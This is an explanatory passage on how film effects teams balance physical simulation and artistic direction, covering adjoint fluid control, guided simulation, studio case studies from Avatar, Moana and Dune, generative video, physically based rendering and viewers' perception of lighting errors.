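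The weight λ sets the trade-off between hitting the target and leaving the fluid alone. Suppose a puff of smoke must move one metre, and each unit of force moves it one metre. If the force is c units, the objective is (1 − c)² + λc², which is smallest when c = 1/(1 + λ).

| Penalty weight λ | Force used | Distance by which the puff falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 cm |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 9 cm |
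| 1 | 0.50 | 50 cm |
| 9 | 0.10 | 90 cm |

Because the penalty squares each force, it also favours many gentle pushes over one large one, much as Chenney and Forsyth's sampler favoured several small tilts over a large one. This usually suits smoke, since a slow drift is less noticeable than a sudden gust. No law of physics fixes λ, so someone has to choose it by trying values and looking at the results.

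Some targets cannot be reached even with λ at zero. An incompressible flow can stretch and fold smoke but cannot compress it. He, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Variational Optimal Transport Operator on Incompressible Flow* that the region where smoke exceeds any given density must therefore keep its volume. For example, a puff of uniform density that fills a tenth of the frame cannot exactly match a letter of the same density that fills a twentieth.

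### How the adjoint method finds the gradient

To improve the forces, the program needs the gradient, the list of J's derivatives, one for each wind. It could find each derivative by changing one wind, rerunning the simulation and comparing the results. *An Adjoint Method for Differentiable Fluid Simulation on Flow Maps* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) uses about 3,000 winds in a single task, so this method would take 3,000 extra simulations for every small improvement. The 2003 program instead computed exact derivatives through each operation of the solver, but the work still grew with the number of winds.

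*Fluid control using the adjoint method* (McNamara, Treuille and colleagues, 2004) removed this obstacle with a program that could find derivatives for simulations with millions of control parameters. It was also the first to give full control of liquids with a free surface, such as splashing water. Stam, who worked on both papers, explains the idea in his *Notes on Adjoint Control of Graphical Simulations*.

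Let xₖ be the change in the whole simulation, in every cell at every step, for a small increase in wind number k. It satisfies a set of linear equations, Axₖ = bₖ, where bₖ is the direct push of that wind and A describes how a change in one place affects the others. The program doesn't need all of xₖ. It needs only g·xₖ, where g records how the mismatch depends on each cell. So it solves a single different equation, Aᵀy = g, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Then

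g·xₖ = (Aᵀy)·xₖ = y·(Axₖ) = y·bₖ

The same solution y therefore works for every wind, and each wind needs only a multiplication that takes little computation. The program adds 2λc for the penalty to get the full gradient.

In practice, solving for y means going through the simulation backwards. In the spike example, suppose the animator wants more smoke in the third cell after two steps. That cell's value is the average of the second and third cells one step earlier, so each of them gets a sensitivity of 0.5. One step further back, the first three cells get sensitivities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. An extra unit of smoke in the second cell at the start would therefore add 0.5 to the target cell, and one in the first cell would add 0.25. A single backward pass gives the effect of every starting cell on the target.

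The backward pass needs the velocities from the forward run, so the program must store or recompute them. Stam's sample code stores up to nine grids of numbers for each time step. For 40 steps on a two-dimensional grid of 128 by 128 cells, that is about six million numbers, and large three-dimensional scenes need far more.

The search runs the simulation, computes J, works backwards to find the gradient, adjusts the winds and repeats. As with rigid bodies, following the gradient may lead to a mediocre answer, and a blurry solver makes this problem worse. When Li and colleagues tried to shape smoke into a dragon, a turtle and a snake, the standard backward-tracing solver missed the targets. It could reach them with better-chosen forces, but the smoke moved unrealistically.

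### Guiding a detailed simulation with an approved one

Often the director has already approved a rough simulation and wants the same motion with more detail. Rerunning the simulation on a finer grid changes the motion, because less energy is lost and small differences grow over time. A smoke plume may curl the other way.

In guided simulation, the artist keeps the large movements of the approved version and lets the fine grid supply the small ones. One simple way is to blur both velocity fields, so that only broad motion remains, and correct the detailed one at each step:

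new velocity = v + s × (blurred approved velocity − blurred v)

Here v is the velocity in the detailed simulation and s is the strength of the guidance, from zero to one. Suppose the approved smoke moves at 3 metres per second on average in some region, while the detailed smoke averages 2, with a small eddy that brings one point to 2.5. At full strength, that point speeds up to 3.5. The average now matches the approved version, and the eddy still adds 0.5 metres per second. At half strength, the point moves at 3.

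Guidance needs only one detailed run and no derivatives, so it takes much less computation than optimisation. However, it can't find a new motion, so if the rough smoke misses its target, the guided smoke will too. An artist can combine the two by optimising on a coarse grid and then guiding a fine one. Both methods correct the flow with an invented force, and guidance also copies the rough version's mistakes, including large swirls that died away too soon. If the blur is too narrow, the correction removes the new detail, and if it is too wide, the smoke can drift away from what the director approved.

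*Fluid-Gen-Zero* (2026) applies a similar idea to an AI video generator, which produces video without running an explicit physical simulation. The generator starts from noise and removes it in stages. A simulated preview steers the parts of the picture that contain fluid, but its influence falls steadily to zero during this process, leaving the generator to fill in the rest.

### Where the control shows

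Control forces can make rigid bodies look self-propelled, and they can make fluids look unnatural too. Smoke normally spreads and mixes, so smoke that gathers from a thin haze into a sharp outline is likely to look like film running backwards. Water that speeds up in mid-air with nothing touching it looks just as unnatural. The audience should notice the control in a scene with a genie, but smoke from a chimney needs to look unguided.

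Chen, Levin and Langlois (2025), in *Fluid Control with Localized Spacetime Windows*, note that artists are often happy with most of a simulation and want to change one splash. In their method, the artist marks a region and says where the splash should go, for instance by drawing a path for its tip. The program optimises forces only in that region, usually for no more than 30 time steps, and then reruns the whole scene with those forces added. They also tested several ways control can go wrong.

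The objective has the usual terms for the mismatch and the size of the forces, and others that penalise abrupt changes in the forces between steps or between neighbouring places. A last term keeps water particles in a buffer zone around the region close to their original paths, so that the edit doesn't disturb the rest of the scene while the program is searching.

When Chen and colleagues gave the program too few steps, it used large, sudden forces and the motion became unrealistic. When it pushed every particle separately, the tip of the splash moved without the water beside it. So they placed the forces on a coarse grid and spread each one smoothly over the nearby particles. If the grid was too fine, the water showed jittery detail, and if it was too coarse, neighbouring particles moved inconsistently. Spacings of 10 to 20 particle radii worked well.

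The savings are large. In a scene with 1.08 million particles, each of three edits involved at most 19,000 particles and fewer than 400 grid points for the forces. In another example, the program optimised forces over only 20 steps to steer a poured stream into one of two containers, and the same forces kept working when it replayed them for the rest of the pour. Chen and colleagues saw no "ghost-force" effect in the result, though they report no ratings by viewers. Their solver is a fluid version of position-based dynamics, so the water is approximate even before anyone edits it.

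Another way to hide the control is to confine it to the starting conditions, as Popović's program could do with a thrown object. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, the program sets the starting positions of one or two vortices so that they carry another vortex to a target. The fluid then moves without any added force. The older solvers they tested failed at this task because their vortices faded too soon.

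He and colleagues instead trained a neural network on pairs of shapes to produce velocities that carry smoke from the first shape to the second. A new pair takes seconds, while the optimisers they compared it with need about an hour. The network's velocities always preserve volume, so the first Navier–Stokes equation holds almost exactly, but the standard training does not include the second. As a check, they work out afterwards what force f would have made the second equation true. Any smooth motion that preserves volume would pass this check if f could be anything, so plausibility depends on how large and how strange the force has to be.

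## How film effects teams mix physics and direction

Effects teams can override physics by adding control forces, by choosing the solver's inputs, or by reshaping, retiming or replacing its output. Which stage they change depends a good deal on when the director first sees the shot and how long the simulation takes to rerun.

### From blocking to approval

An effects shot usually begins with blocking, when the crew settles camera positions, rough shapes and timing. Artists then run a simulation and show it to supervisors and the director, who give comments, known as notes. The artists make changes and show it again until the director approves it. Large water scenes typically go through this process in layers, according to *Pahi* (Stomakhin, Lesser and colleagues, 2023), an account of the water tools for *Avatar: The Way of Water*. Supervisors approve the main body of water first, and artists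 then add foam and spray.

Blocking can commit a shot to physically impossible motion before anyone runs a solver. Stomakhin and colleagues say that the waves in earlier handovers were often stand-ins, such as hand-bent planes or animated cylinders. Real water could not have moved at the speeds and heights shown, so the artists had to apply layers of warping to the simulated water until it matched. In deep water, a wave's speed depends on its length. A wave 100 metres long travels at about 12.5 metres per second, and one that travels twice as fast must be four times as long. If a director has approved a 100-metre wave that crosses the frame at 25 metres per second, no physically accurate simulation will reproduce it.

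Late changes take longer when more finished work depends on the part being changed. In one *Way of Water* shot, a 28-metre whale-like creature called Payakan leaps out of the sea. The final main simulation took 18 hours on a single machine, and each extra layer of spray or mist took another six. Adding more mist therefore took about six hours of computing. Changing the leap itself would have taken at least 24, because the artists would have had to rerun the main water simulation and then every layer that depended on it.

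### A flood drawn like a character

Disney's team on *Tangled* tried to get most of the directors' notes early. For a sequence in which a dam bursts, an effects animator supplied rough fluid simulations while the layout team was still planning the shots. Each pass took a few days, which let the directors "play with the sequence freely", according to *Choreographing Destruction* by Boggs, Chai and colleagues. This led to new shots, including one that plunges the audience down the flooded cavern.

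The directors wanted water like the hand-drawn water in *Pinocchio* and *Fantasia*, which is heavily stylised but still recognisable as water. Boggs and colleagues took their rules from the twelve principles of animation, guidelines that Disney's animators developed for characters. Two of the principles are anticipation, as when a character crouches before jumping, and exaggeration. A fluid solver doesn't model either, and Boggs and colleagues found them especially hard to achieve with physically based methods.

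The artists used the solver mainly as a source of shapes, and the finished flood did not have to obey the equations that each simulation did. Once the directors were happy with the rough version, the artists ran detailed simulations to the same timing, then sped up or slowed down the results to control the anticipation and energy of the flow. When a splash had to land on an exact frame, they sometimes ran several simulations separately and merged them before building the surface of the water. Finally, they sculpted that surface with deformation tools and added foam and spray.

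### A sea that gives a high five

For *Moana*, Disney built a new fluid solver called Splash. Frost, Stomakhin and Narita (2017) call its simulations physically accurate but include no comparison with real water. The sea also had to act as a character in the story, so they had to animate water "defying physics, yet remaining in a grounded sense of possibility".

The departments divided the performance between them. Riggers built a controllable figure, as they would for any character, and layout artists sculpted it to suit the composition of the shot. Animators then gave it its broad movements and timing. Only then did the effects artists add water, in three steps:

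1. A simple wire simulation made parts of the figure lag behind the rest, as something fluid would.
2. A guided fluid simulation ran over the figure's surface. It followed flow curves, which the artists could comb by hand, and the solver constantly created and removed particles to keep the amount of water steady.
3. A blending control let the artists mix the simulated surface with the animators' plain shape, to make the water busier or calmer.

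The fluid simulation usually ran while the figure held a resting pose, and the software then attached the result to the moving figure. The water therefore could not respond to the figure's movements. If the figure swung sharply to one side, the water on its surface would not fly outwards unless an artist added that motion.

Frost and colleagues kept natural swells and flows in the designed shapes and limited human-like features because they wanted the character to read as the whole ocean. They also brought back physical motion at the end of an action. When the sea gives Moana a high five, her hand triggers a second simulation that throws out water from the point of contact. As the figure sinks back, noise erodes the directed shape, and particles that obey gravity replace it.

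The film also parts the ocean twice. In the gentler scene, when Moana is a toddler, the artists modelled the walls of water by hand and kept them very smooth so the audience could see deep into them, as in an aquarium. In some scenes they changed the index of refraction, which sets how much water bends light. For the climax, they simulated a few detailed panels of wall and reused them along the trench, mirroring the copies and shifting their timing.

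### Changing a simulation after it has finished

*Tangled*'s artists reshaped water after simulating it, and DreamWorks did something similar with solid objects. Lee's *Art Directing Rigid Body Dynamics as a Post-process* starts with a motion that the director has already approved, which the software replays from disk. A program scatters points inside each object, with more of them in creases and where impacts occur, and splits the object into small pieces around those points. The pieces follow the approved motion until the gap between neighbours passes a threshold. The program then releases them, and a solver simulates their fall.

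Simulating wood that bends before it snaps normally requires a slower kind of solver. Lee instead joined rigid pieces with springs and wrapped a smooth surface around them. The surface tears where the pieces drift far enough apart. Because the tearing is computed after the simulation, an artist can adjust a number to change when the wood snaps or how wide the tear opens.

In *Mr. Peabody & Sherman*, a time machine reassembles a broken Trojan Horse. DreamWorks artists first used a simulation and a lot of keyframing to make the horse break apart. Once the director approved this, they added splinters and bending wood, then played the result backwards. To make the reversed motion more interesting, they had each piece speed up and slow down gently, and disturbed its path so that different forces seemed to be guiding it. A real broken horse would never move this way, but the audience knows that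 the time machine is causing it.

Lee says that such effects can take months to reach approval and that this simulation took a week. That is the studio's own estimate, and there is no second version of the shot to compare. With this method, pieces that are still replaying the approved motion can't react to anything added later, so a new splinter can bounce off a beam but can't push it aside. If the director wants the beam to fall somewhere else, the artists have to start over.

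### More physics on *Avatar: The Way of Water*

By contrast, Stomakhin and colleagues at the effects company Wētā FX chose physically based methods for *The Way of Water*, even where they were slower. They argued that artists would need fewer attempts to get something convincing. The film needed 2,225 shots with water, and work on the tools began in 2017 with a set of difficult test shots.

Pahi is a toolset for simulating water, named after a Tahitian ship with two hulls. Its developers first hoped for a single system that would simulate all water at once, but it would have had to cover everything from 100-metre splashes to drips thinner than a millimetre. The toolset they built instead ranges from what they call "reference engineering-grade solvers" to tools that hardly simulate at all.

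| Tool | How it produces the water | What artists can direct |
|---|---|---|
| Thin film | Solves the fluid equations, with surface tension and viscosity, on cells of about a millimetre or less | Where the film starts and how thick it is |
| Spray system | Simulates water, spray, mist and air together, usually on cells of 5 to 20 centimetres | When water breaks up, into how many droplets, and how hard the air drags on it |
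| Ocean surface | Adds together many simple waves in proportions typical of real seas | The mix of waves |
| Residual wetness | Slides droplets and trickles along curves on the skin, with no fluid simulation | Their paths, timing and height |

The ocean tool also solved the problem with the bent planes and cylinders. It ran fast enough for the crew to use on stage, so the director composed his shots with waves that a solver could later reproduce.

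The spray system turns a water particle into spray when it is moving fast enough (2.5 metres per second by default) and is close to free fall or has few neighbours, among other conditions. It then splits the particle into as many as 32 droplets, drawing their sizes from a distribution in which a droplet of half the radius is four times as likely. Stomakhin and colleagues adapted this distribution from a formula other researchers had devised for bubbles in breaking waves, and changed the exponent because the result looked right.

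Even with its more physically accurate tools, the team sometimes chose control over accuracy. It first simulated air and water together, which was accurate but gave artists no simple way to adjust how strongly the wind moved the water. The team replaced this with a cruder method in which air flows around the water as if the water were solid and pulls on its surface with an adjustable drag. Pockets of trapped air then caused unnatural spurts of mist, so the team capped the speed difference between air and water at 10 metres per second when calculating the drag.

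Stomakhin and colleagues call the overall trade-off "a major win". It kept the look consistent across the work of a large crew, many of them junior artists. It also reduced flexibility, and for several heavily directed shots senior artists had to abandon the standard tools and build something specific to each shot.

### The eight-day droplets

The most physically accurate of these tools was also the slowest. For one scene, it simulated water running off the skin of Na'vi children fighting on a beach. A single run took eight days, Alexey Stomakhin said in befores & afters' *The water droplets on the kids fighting on the beach* (2023).

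Water on skin needs much smaller simulation cells than a large splash, mainly because of surface tension. Surface tension hardly affects water on cells a centimetre or more across, so a solver can leave it out of a large splash. On skin, it pulls water into sheets, threads and beads, which only tiny cells can capture. Wētā's best setting used cells 0.6 millimetres wide. The whale shot used 5-centimetre cells, and filling the same space with the smaller ones takes nearly 600,000 times as many.

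Surface tension also requires shorter time steps, because the smallest ripples it causes travel the fastest and the solver has to track them. Stomakhin's team took 10 to 20 steps per frame at 48 frames a second, or 480 to 960 steps for each second of film.

The team had used close to 10 million particles to cover one face with water for an earlier film, *Alita: Battle Angel*, but whole bodies needed hundreds of millions. To reduce computation, the program added particles only where a body was emerging from the sea and deleted them when they fell back in. This helped less on the beach, where every child was wet. Each run took eight days, so two rounds of notes would have added more than two weeks of computing.

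For characters who were only damp, the team used the residual wetness tool. It draws curves down the skin, each attracted to the earlier ones, because real trickles tend to follow paths that are already wet. The tool can compute any frame without computing the ones before it, so an artist can check a change immediately. Stomakhin described it as more art-directed than physical, but also said it added an "unbelievable level of realism", which suggests that he didn't think realism always required eight days of physics simulation.

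### Real water for the actors, directed splashes for the creatures

Film-makers often suspend actors on wires and add the water later, but the director James Cameron put his cast in a tank. Stomakhin gave a technical reason for this in Fired by Design's *Total immersion*. An actor on wires can move an arm faster than water would allow. The solver then treats the arm as an object that nothing can slow down, and the simulated water churns and bubbles too much. Water resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, so moving an arm twice as fast takes about four times the force. In the tank, the actors met that resistance, so the solver received motion that a body in water could make.

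The crew couldn't film invented creatures in a tank. For the whale-like tulkun, Cameron wanted splashes that matched footage of real whales. But the skimwings, which look like winged crocodiles, beat their tails so violently in the final battle that the solver produced "all sorts of different splashes that the director didn't like". Cameron wanted the trail each tail left on the water to follow a particular curve. The artists tuned the splashes until he was satisfied, and Stomakhin said that not all of their decisions were physically based.

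The solver's splash for the skimwings may well have been physically accurate. An animator had chosen how the tail moved, just as an actor on wires would have chosen how an arm moved, and a real tail moving that way might make an ugly splash. Stomakhin described a general habit of running the solver first, then breaking the laws of physics "just slightly" when a supervisor or the director said that the shot didn't tell the story.

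### Sandworms in believable sand

The sandworms of *Dune* (2021) and *Dune: Part Two* (2024) break the laws of physics more openly. They are about 400 metres long and race through solid desert. Mike Seymour, a lecturer who co-founded the effects publication fxguide, pointed out in *Lights, camera, physics simulations* (Brockmeier, 2025) that such a body would meet enormous resistance from the sand. The films' director, Denis Villeneuve, said in Interview Magazine's *Denis Villeneuve Takes Guillermo del Toro Inside the World of Dune* that audiences would believe in the worm as long as its surroundings responded to it properly.

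At the effects company DNEG, animators moved the worm as the shot required, and the software used the worm's velocity to make the dune collapse. The sand never slowed the worm. Gero Grimm, who led part of the effects team on the first film, told SideFX (2022), the maker of the simulation software, that his artists had studied videos of dune buggies and ploughs and read scientific papers on sand. They learned that dry sand settles at a slope of about 32 degrees, and that an explosion throws it up in clumps that crumble from the outside. To imitate the crumbling, they measured the density of the sand in every frame and applied strong air drag wherever the sand was thin. Dense clumps then fell normally while loose sand streamed away from them.

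New versions of these shots took three or four days, and sometimes a week. To save time, the team cut one large simulation into about twenty small ones. Each took perhaps half an hour, compared with thirty hours for the large one. Sand in one part could no longer push sand in the next, which is physically wrong, but Grimm said that with clever cutting "you don't see that".

For *Part Two*, DNEG let the director make decisions earlier. According to DNEG's *Return to Arrakis for a closer look at our Oscar®-nominated work* (2025), its artists first simulated the worm's wake with particles the size of beach balls, then tennis balls, then grains. A tennis ball is about a sixth as wide as a beach ball, so filling the same space takes some 200 times as many. Villeneuve could ask for a different wake at the beach-ball stage, before the artists ran the finer simulations. He also put the look he wanted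 ahead of physical accuracy in the film's atomic explosion, rejecting the usual mushroom cloud in favour of something more like a giant petrol fire.

### Weight and scale

The *Dune* and *Tangled* teams both name scale as one of their main difficulties. Boggs and colleagues had to keep the flood "slow enough to feel large". The reason lies in how things fall. An object dropped from rest falls ½gt² in time t, where g is the strength of gravity. If an artist plays a simulation at half speed, only t/2 of simulated time has passed, and the object has fallen

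½g(t/2)² = ½(g/4)t².

Playing footage at half speed makes gravity look a quarter as strong, so a viewer who assumes ordinary gravity should take everything in the picture to be four times as large. The same relation between size and time explains why huge things can seem weightless when they move too fast. An object takes about 0.6 seconds to fall 1.8 metres and about 6 seconds to fall 180 metres, so a giant that topples as quickly as a person looks like a person in a costume, or like something hollow.

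Droplets show the scale of a scene because surface tension rarely lets falling water drops grow beyond a few millimetres across, whatever made the splash. A 5-millimetre drop is easy to see beside a 28-centimetre toy whale. If the drops around the 28-metre Payakan were in the same proportion, they would be half a metre wide and the animal would look like a toy. A solver with 5-centimetre cells cannot form fine droplets by itself, so Wētā's system splits its spray and mist into smaller particles of mixed sizes.

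This physics is sound, but claims about how much audiences care about it rest on craft opinion. Boggs and colleagues report no viewer tests of their rule about slow water. Christopher Batty, who develops fluid simulation at the University of Waterloo, told Brockmeier that people are good at noticing when a liquid's volume suddenly changes or it flows in a strange direction, but he cited no measurements. The studios' own people caught the failures that the studios document. Cameron rejected the skimwings' splashes. Wētā's researchers calculated how the stickiness of foam should change when one particle represents many bubbles, then dropped the correction because the foam lost its interesting structures. These accounts include no finished shot that cinema audiences rejected for looking weightless or too small, but a studio describing its own award-winning work has little reason to mention one.

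### Generated water in 2026

Some productions now use AI video generators instead of physics simulation. *The Old Stories: Moses*, a miniseries with Ben Kingsley that reached Amazon Prime Video in May 2026, used generators from Kling AI and Luma AI to create the Red Sea. The Miami Herald reported that its maker, Jon Erwin, produced the water and tidal waves in less than an hour, where the traditional process would have taken weeks. The actors performed in front of large screens showing generated backgrounds. According to TheWrap's *Hollywood's AI Appetite Has Sped Up*, the crew could change the time of day or add details and background characters almost in real time.

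That speed lets a director reject twenty versions of a wave in the time a solver needs to produce one, but it is harder to keep most of a version and change the rest. In *The Limits of Disruption*, by Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, effects artists explain why this matters. Studio pipelines depend on determinism, meaning that the same inputs give the same output every time, so one department can build on what another has finished. The artists complained that in generated sequences characters drifted, edges jittered and the lighting did not match. One said that such models have no "persistent internal idea of a character, environment, or scene". Another said that half the job was interpreting notes such as "Make it cooler but warmer", which rely on shared context.

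Narayan and colleagues spoke to only 15 artists, in the first half of 2025, and video generators have improved a great deal since. But the difference in controls remains. On the Payakan shot, an artist could keep the approved sea and rerun the mist with a new threshold. A generator that works from text or pictures has no such threshold, and a new instruction may alter parts of the wave that the director liked.

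Several teams get round this by controlling what goes into the generator. Netflix's effects company Eyeline made a generative effects shot for *El Eternauta* in 2025. Eyeline's Baillie said in TheWrap's *Inside Netflix's Bid to Supercharge Faster, More Efficient VFX Through Virtual Production* that the company uses the same models anyone can buy, and that its advantage is in how it prepares the inputs. Runway, which sells generative tools, says in *Netflix and FutureCel Still Let the Story Be the Why* that Eyeline combined photography, traditional effects and generated crowds to fill stadiums for the World Cup drama *Brazil '70*.

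In the short film *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* (2026), the generator determined even less of the result. Connie He, a former Pixar storyboard artist, told TheWrap that her team fully animated the film and then used a custom Google DeepMind model to add a hand-drawn look. The animators therefore chose every movement. She thought this process had probably made the film more expensive than traditional animation would have been.

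## Simulated light: accuracy, editing and what viewers notice

Since about 2010, film-makers have simulated light more accurately, though they often still depart from physics when simulating motion. Their renderers now compute much of what lighting artists used to fake by hand. Experiments suggest that viewers miss many lighting errors, so the pressure for accuracy probably came more from film-makers than from audiences.

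### The rendering equation

Renderers that aim for physical accuracy solve one equation, or approximate it. Debattista, Bashford-Rogers and colleagues, in *Subjective Evaluation of High-Fidelity Virtual Environments for Driving Simulations*, write it in essentially this form:

Lₒ(x, ωₒ) = Lₑ(x, ωₒ) + ∫ Lᵢ(x, ωᵢ) f(x, ωᵢ, ωₒ) |N·ωᵢ| dωᵢ

- Lₒ is the light that leaves a point x on a surface in the direction ωₒ, for instance towards the camera.
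- Lₑ is the light that the surface gives off itself. It is zero for everything except lamps, flames, screens and the like.
- Lᵢ is the light that arrives at x from the direction ωᵢ.
- f describes the material. It sets how strongly light arriving from ωᵢ leaves along ωₒ. Its full name is the bidirectional reflectance distribution function, or BRDF.
- |N·ωᵢ| is the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and N, the perpendicular to the surface. A beam that arrives at 60 degrees from the perpendicular spreads over twice the area, so each point gets half as much light.

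The integral adds up the light from every direction above the surface.

The equation is hard to solve because it refers to itself. A wall receives light from the carpet, which in turn receives light from the wall. Path tracing, the standard method for high-quality images, follows random paths from the camera as they bounce around the scene and averages the light they carry. Too few paths leave the image speckled with noise. Quadrupling the number of paths halves the noise, and as the number grows, the average approaches the correct answer for the scene as modelled.

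### Energy conservation

A surface that isn't a light source can't send out more light than it receives. In symbols, for every incoming direction ωᵢ,

∫ f(x, ωᵢ, ωₒ) |N·ωₒ| dωₒ ≤ 1

For an ideal matte surface, f is a constant, ρ/π, where ρ is the fraction of light reflected. The cosine factor integrates to π over the hemisphere, so the full integral equals ρ, and the rule requires ρ to be at most 1.

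The rule that a surface can't reflect more light than it receives matters most when light bounces many times. In a closed room where every surface reflects a fraction ρ of the light that reaches it, the total light is 1 + ρ + ρ² + …, or 1/(1 − ρ), times what the lamps supply directly. That is twice the direct light when ρ is 0.5 and ten times when ρ is 0.9. If a badly designed material reflects 1.05 times what it receives, the light grows with each bounce and is over 130 times as strong after a hundred bounces.

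Shiny materials can break the rule less obviously. The Phong model, an older formula for highlights, makes f proportional to cosᵉα, where α is the angle away from a perfect mirror reflection and a larger exponent e gives a smaller, sharper highlight. In the plain version, the peak stays equally bright as the highlight shrinks, so a more polished surface reflects less light in total. Raising e from 10 to 100 cuts the total by a factor of about 8.5. The normalised version that Debattista and colleagues used multiplies the highlight by (e + 2)/2π, which makes the peak brighter as the highlight shrinks and keeps the total roughly constant.

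An artist who makes a plain Phong surface shinier under a small lamp may not notice the problem, because the peak of the highlight looks right. Beside a large window, the same object's reflection is far too dim, and someone has to adjust the material again for that shot.

### From hand-placed lights to physical materials

Film artists corrected lighting by hand in much the same way. Suppose sunlight falls on a red carpet and should cast a pink glow on the wall. If the renderer computes only the light that comes straight from the sun, an artist must add a hidden pink lamp near the floor to create the glow. When the director asks for evening light, the sunny patch moves across the room and the artist has to move the lamp. A renderer that follows light from surface to surface updates the glow automatically.

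Hoffman, Gotanda and colleagues (2010) taught a course for practitioners on the move to physically grounded models, *Physically-Based Shading Models in Film and Game Production*. They said that these models had been known for years but had only recently begun to replace "ad-hoc" ones. The older models needed "laborious tweaking", while materials that conserve energy looked right under many kinds of lighting. They said this applied to both stylised and photorealistic scenes. A cartoon kitchen also has to look right by day and by night, preferably without the designer having to repaint its materials.

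This testimony comes from people who had adopted the new methods and were recommending them, and no one has counted the corrections on two matched productions. The argument still has a sound mathematical basis, as the window example shows.

### Disney's compromise

*Physically-Based Shading at Disney* (Burley, 2012) describes a model that Walt Disney Animation Studios developed for *Wreck-It Ralph*. Burley began with measurements of how real materials reflect light and used them to find where existing formulas fell short. He aimed to give artists enough control while keeping the model simple and robust. *Disney BRDF*, a University of Illinois course page for programmers, describes the model as a hybrid of physically derived mathematics, artist-friendly parameters and appearances backed by observation.

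The artist picks one colour and sets ten sliders, with names such as "metallic", "roughness" and "sheen", that run from zero to one. Some of them stand in for a physical quantity. Clear plastic or glass reflects a fraction ((n − 1)/(n + 1))² of the light that strikes it head-on, where n is the index of refraction. For n = 1.5 this is 4 per cent. Few artists think in indices of refraction, so the model has a "specular" slider that covers reflections from 0 to 8 per cent, with ordinary plastic in the middle. The model also squares the roughness value before using it, so that equal movements of the slider produce changes that look more nearly equal.

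The model isn't strictly physical. Measured rough materials often look brighter towards their edges than an ideal matte surface would, and the model imitates this with

f = (colour/π) × (1 + (F − 1)(1 − cos θᵢ)⁵) × (1 + (F − 1)(1 − cos θₒ)⁵)

Here θᵢ and θₒ are the angles of the incoming and outgoing light from the perpendicular, and F is ½ + 2 × roughness × cos²θ_d, where θ_d is half the angle between the two directions. When incoming light skims the surface, the first bracket equals F. At full roughness, F averages 1.5 over the outgoing directions, so a pure white surface returns about 1.5 times the light that reaches it at that angle, which breaks energy conservation. Few surfaces in a film are that white, that rough and lit from that angle, which makes the fault easier to tolerate.

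Disney used this model for every material except hair. Burley writes in *Extending the Disney BRDF to a BSDF with Integrated Subsurface Scattering* that the studio kept the model unmodified for *Frozen*, while still approximating indirect light and computing refraction separately. Physically based materials were therefore useful to Disney's artists before the studio simulated every bounce of light.

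Artists can still change a scene that uses physically based materials. For *Moana*, Disney's team changed how strongly the water bent light to an unrealistic value, and the renderer computed the results consistently from that value.

### The black hole in *Interstellar*

The makers of Christopher Nolan's *Interstellar* (2014) computed light very accurately and then decided how much of the result to use. In May 2013 Nolan asked DNEG, then called Double Negative, and the physicist Kip Thorne for realistic images of Gargantua, a spinning black hole circled by a disc of glowing gas. In *Gravitational Lensing by Spinning Black Holes in Astrophysics* (2015), James, von Tunzelmann and colleagues describe the renderer they wrote and the changes that Nolan and the effects supervisor, Paul Franklin, made to its pictures.

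An ordinary renderer assumes that light travels in straight lines between surfaces. Near a black hole it follows curves, so the program solved Einstein's equations for the path of light through the space around the hole:

1. It started with a narrow circular beam at one pixel of the camera.
2. It traced the beam backwards through curved space until it reached the disc or the distant stars. By then, gravity had usually stretched its cross-section into an ellipse.
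3. It added up all the light coming from inside that ellipse.
4. It worked out how motion and gravity changed the colour and brightness of that light on its way to the camera.

Astrophysicists generally trace single rays instead of beams. A single ray can hit a tiny star in one frame and miss it in the next, so the star flickers. James and colleagues put smoothness ahead of speed when rendering their IMAX frames, which had 23 million pixels each.

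Bent light creates the film's most famous image, in which the disc seems to rise over the black hole and loop underneath it. The arch above is the far side of the disc, whose light travels up over the hole and then bends down to the camera.

The film-makers changed the spin first. In the story, Gargantua must spin at close to the maximum possible rate to slow time enough for people near it. From close by, a black hole spinning that fast has a shadow flattened on one side, several images of the disc crowded along the flat edge, and a disc that looks off-centre. Nolan and Franklin thought this would confuse a mass audience, so they rendered the hole at 0.6 of the maximum spin.

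They also left out the changes in colour and brightness caused by the disc's motion. One side moves towards the camera at about 0.55 times the speed of light, and the other moves away at the same speed. Together, motion and gravity multiply the light's frequency by about 1.5 on the approaching side and about 0.4 on the receding side. The gas is at 4,500 kelvin, so the approaching side should look like gas at about 6,750 kelvin and the receding side like gas at about 1,800 kelvin, roughly the colour of a candle flame.

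The brightness differs even more. The intensity at each shifted frequency changes with the cube of the shift, so it is multiplied by about 3.4 on one side and 0.06 on the other, a ratio of more than fifty to one. James and colleagues computed this image, which they say is what an observer near the hole would see. It was so lopsided, with the hole's shadow barely visible, that they call it "obviously unacceptable" for the film.

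Artists designed the disc itself, using astrophysicists' images as a guide. They made it thin and cool compared with the discs that astronomers observe, so that X-rays and gamma rays would not kill the travellers. The program could not render one shot, looking back from inside the black hole, because its coordinates break down at the edge of the hole. Artists assembled that image by hand from other renderings.

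The film-makers then added the soft glow that real lenses produce by scattering light, which audiences are used to seeing. The team photographed a point of light through the lenses that Nolan uses, measured how each one spread it, and spread every point of the computed image in the same way. The glow hides detail in the disc, and an astrophysicist would want to remove it, but it is physically accurate for the camera and makes the computed shots match the filmed ones.

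The paper reports no test with viewers, so it is unknown whether the accurate picture would have confused audiences. The accurate program let Nolan and Franklin see exactly what each omission did. James and colleagues also used it to study how stars appear from close to a black hole spinning at 0.999 of the maximum, research for which the film's own pictures would have been no use.

### Lighting errors that viewers miss

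Compositors, who combine images from different sources into one shot, work hard to keep the direction of the light consistent. In *Perceiving Illumination Inconsistencies in Scenes*, Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha (2001) tested whether people notice when it isn't.

Ostrovsky and colleagues showed people groups of 4, 9 or 12 identical cubes. In half of the displays, one cube was lit at right angles to the light on the rest. When all the cubes faced the same way, people spotted the odd one in about 90 per cent of cases after 120 milliseconds. But they could have done that by looking for a mismatched pattern, without thinking about light. So the researchers turned each cube to a random angle. The best average score fell to 65 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

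They then altered photographs of real scenes so that the direction of the light differed by 90 degrees on average between parts of the picture. People saw 23 pairs, each with one altered and one unaltered scene, and had to pick the altered one. With one second per picture they did no better than chance. With five seconds they were right 70 per cent of the time. If they guessed whenever they saw nothing wrong, they detected the error in about 40 per cent of pairs. These people knew what to look for, whereas others in a preliminary test had to pick out the "doctored" pictures without being told about lighting, and were still at chance after five seconds.

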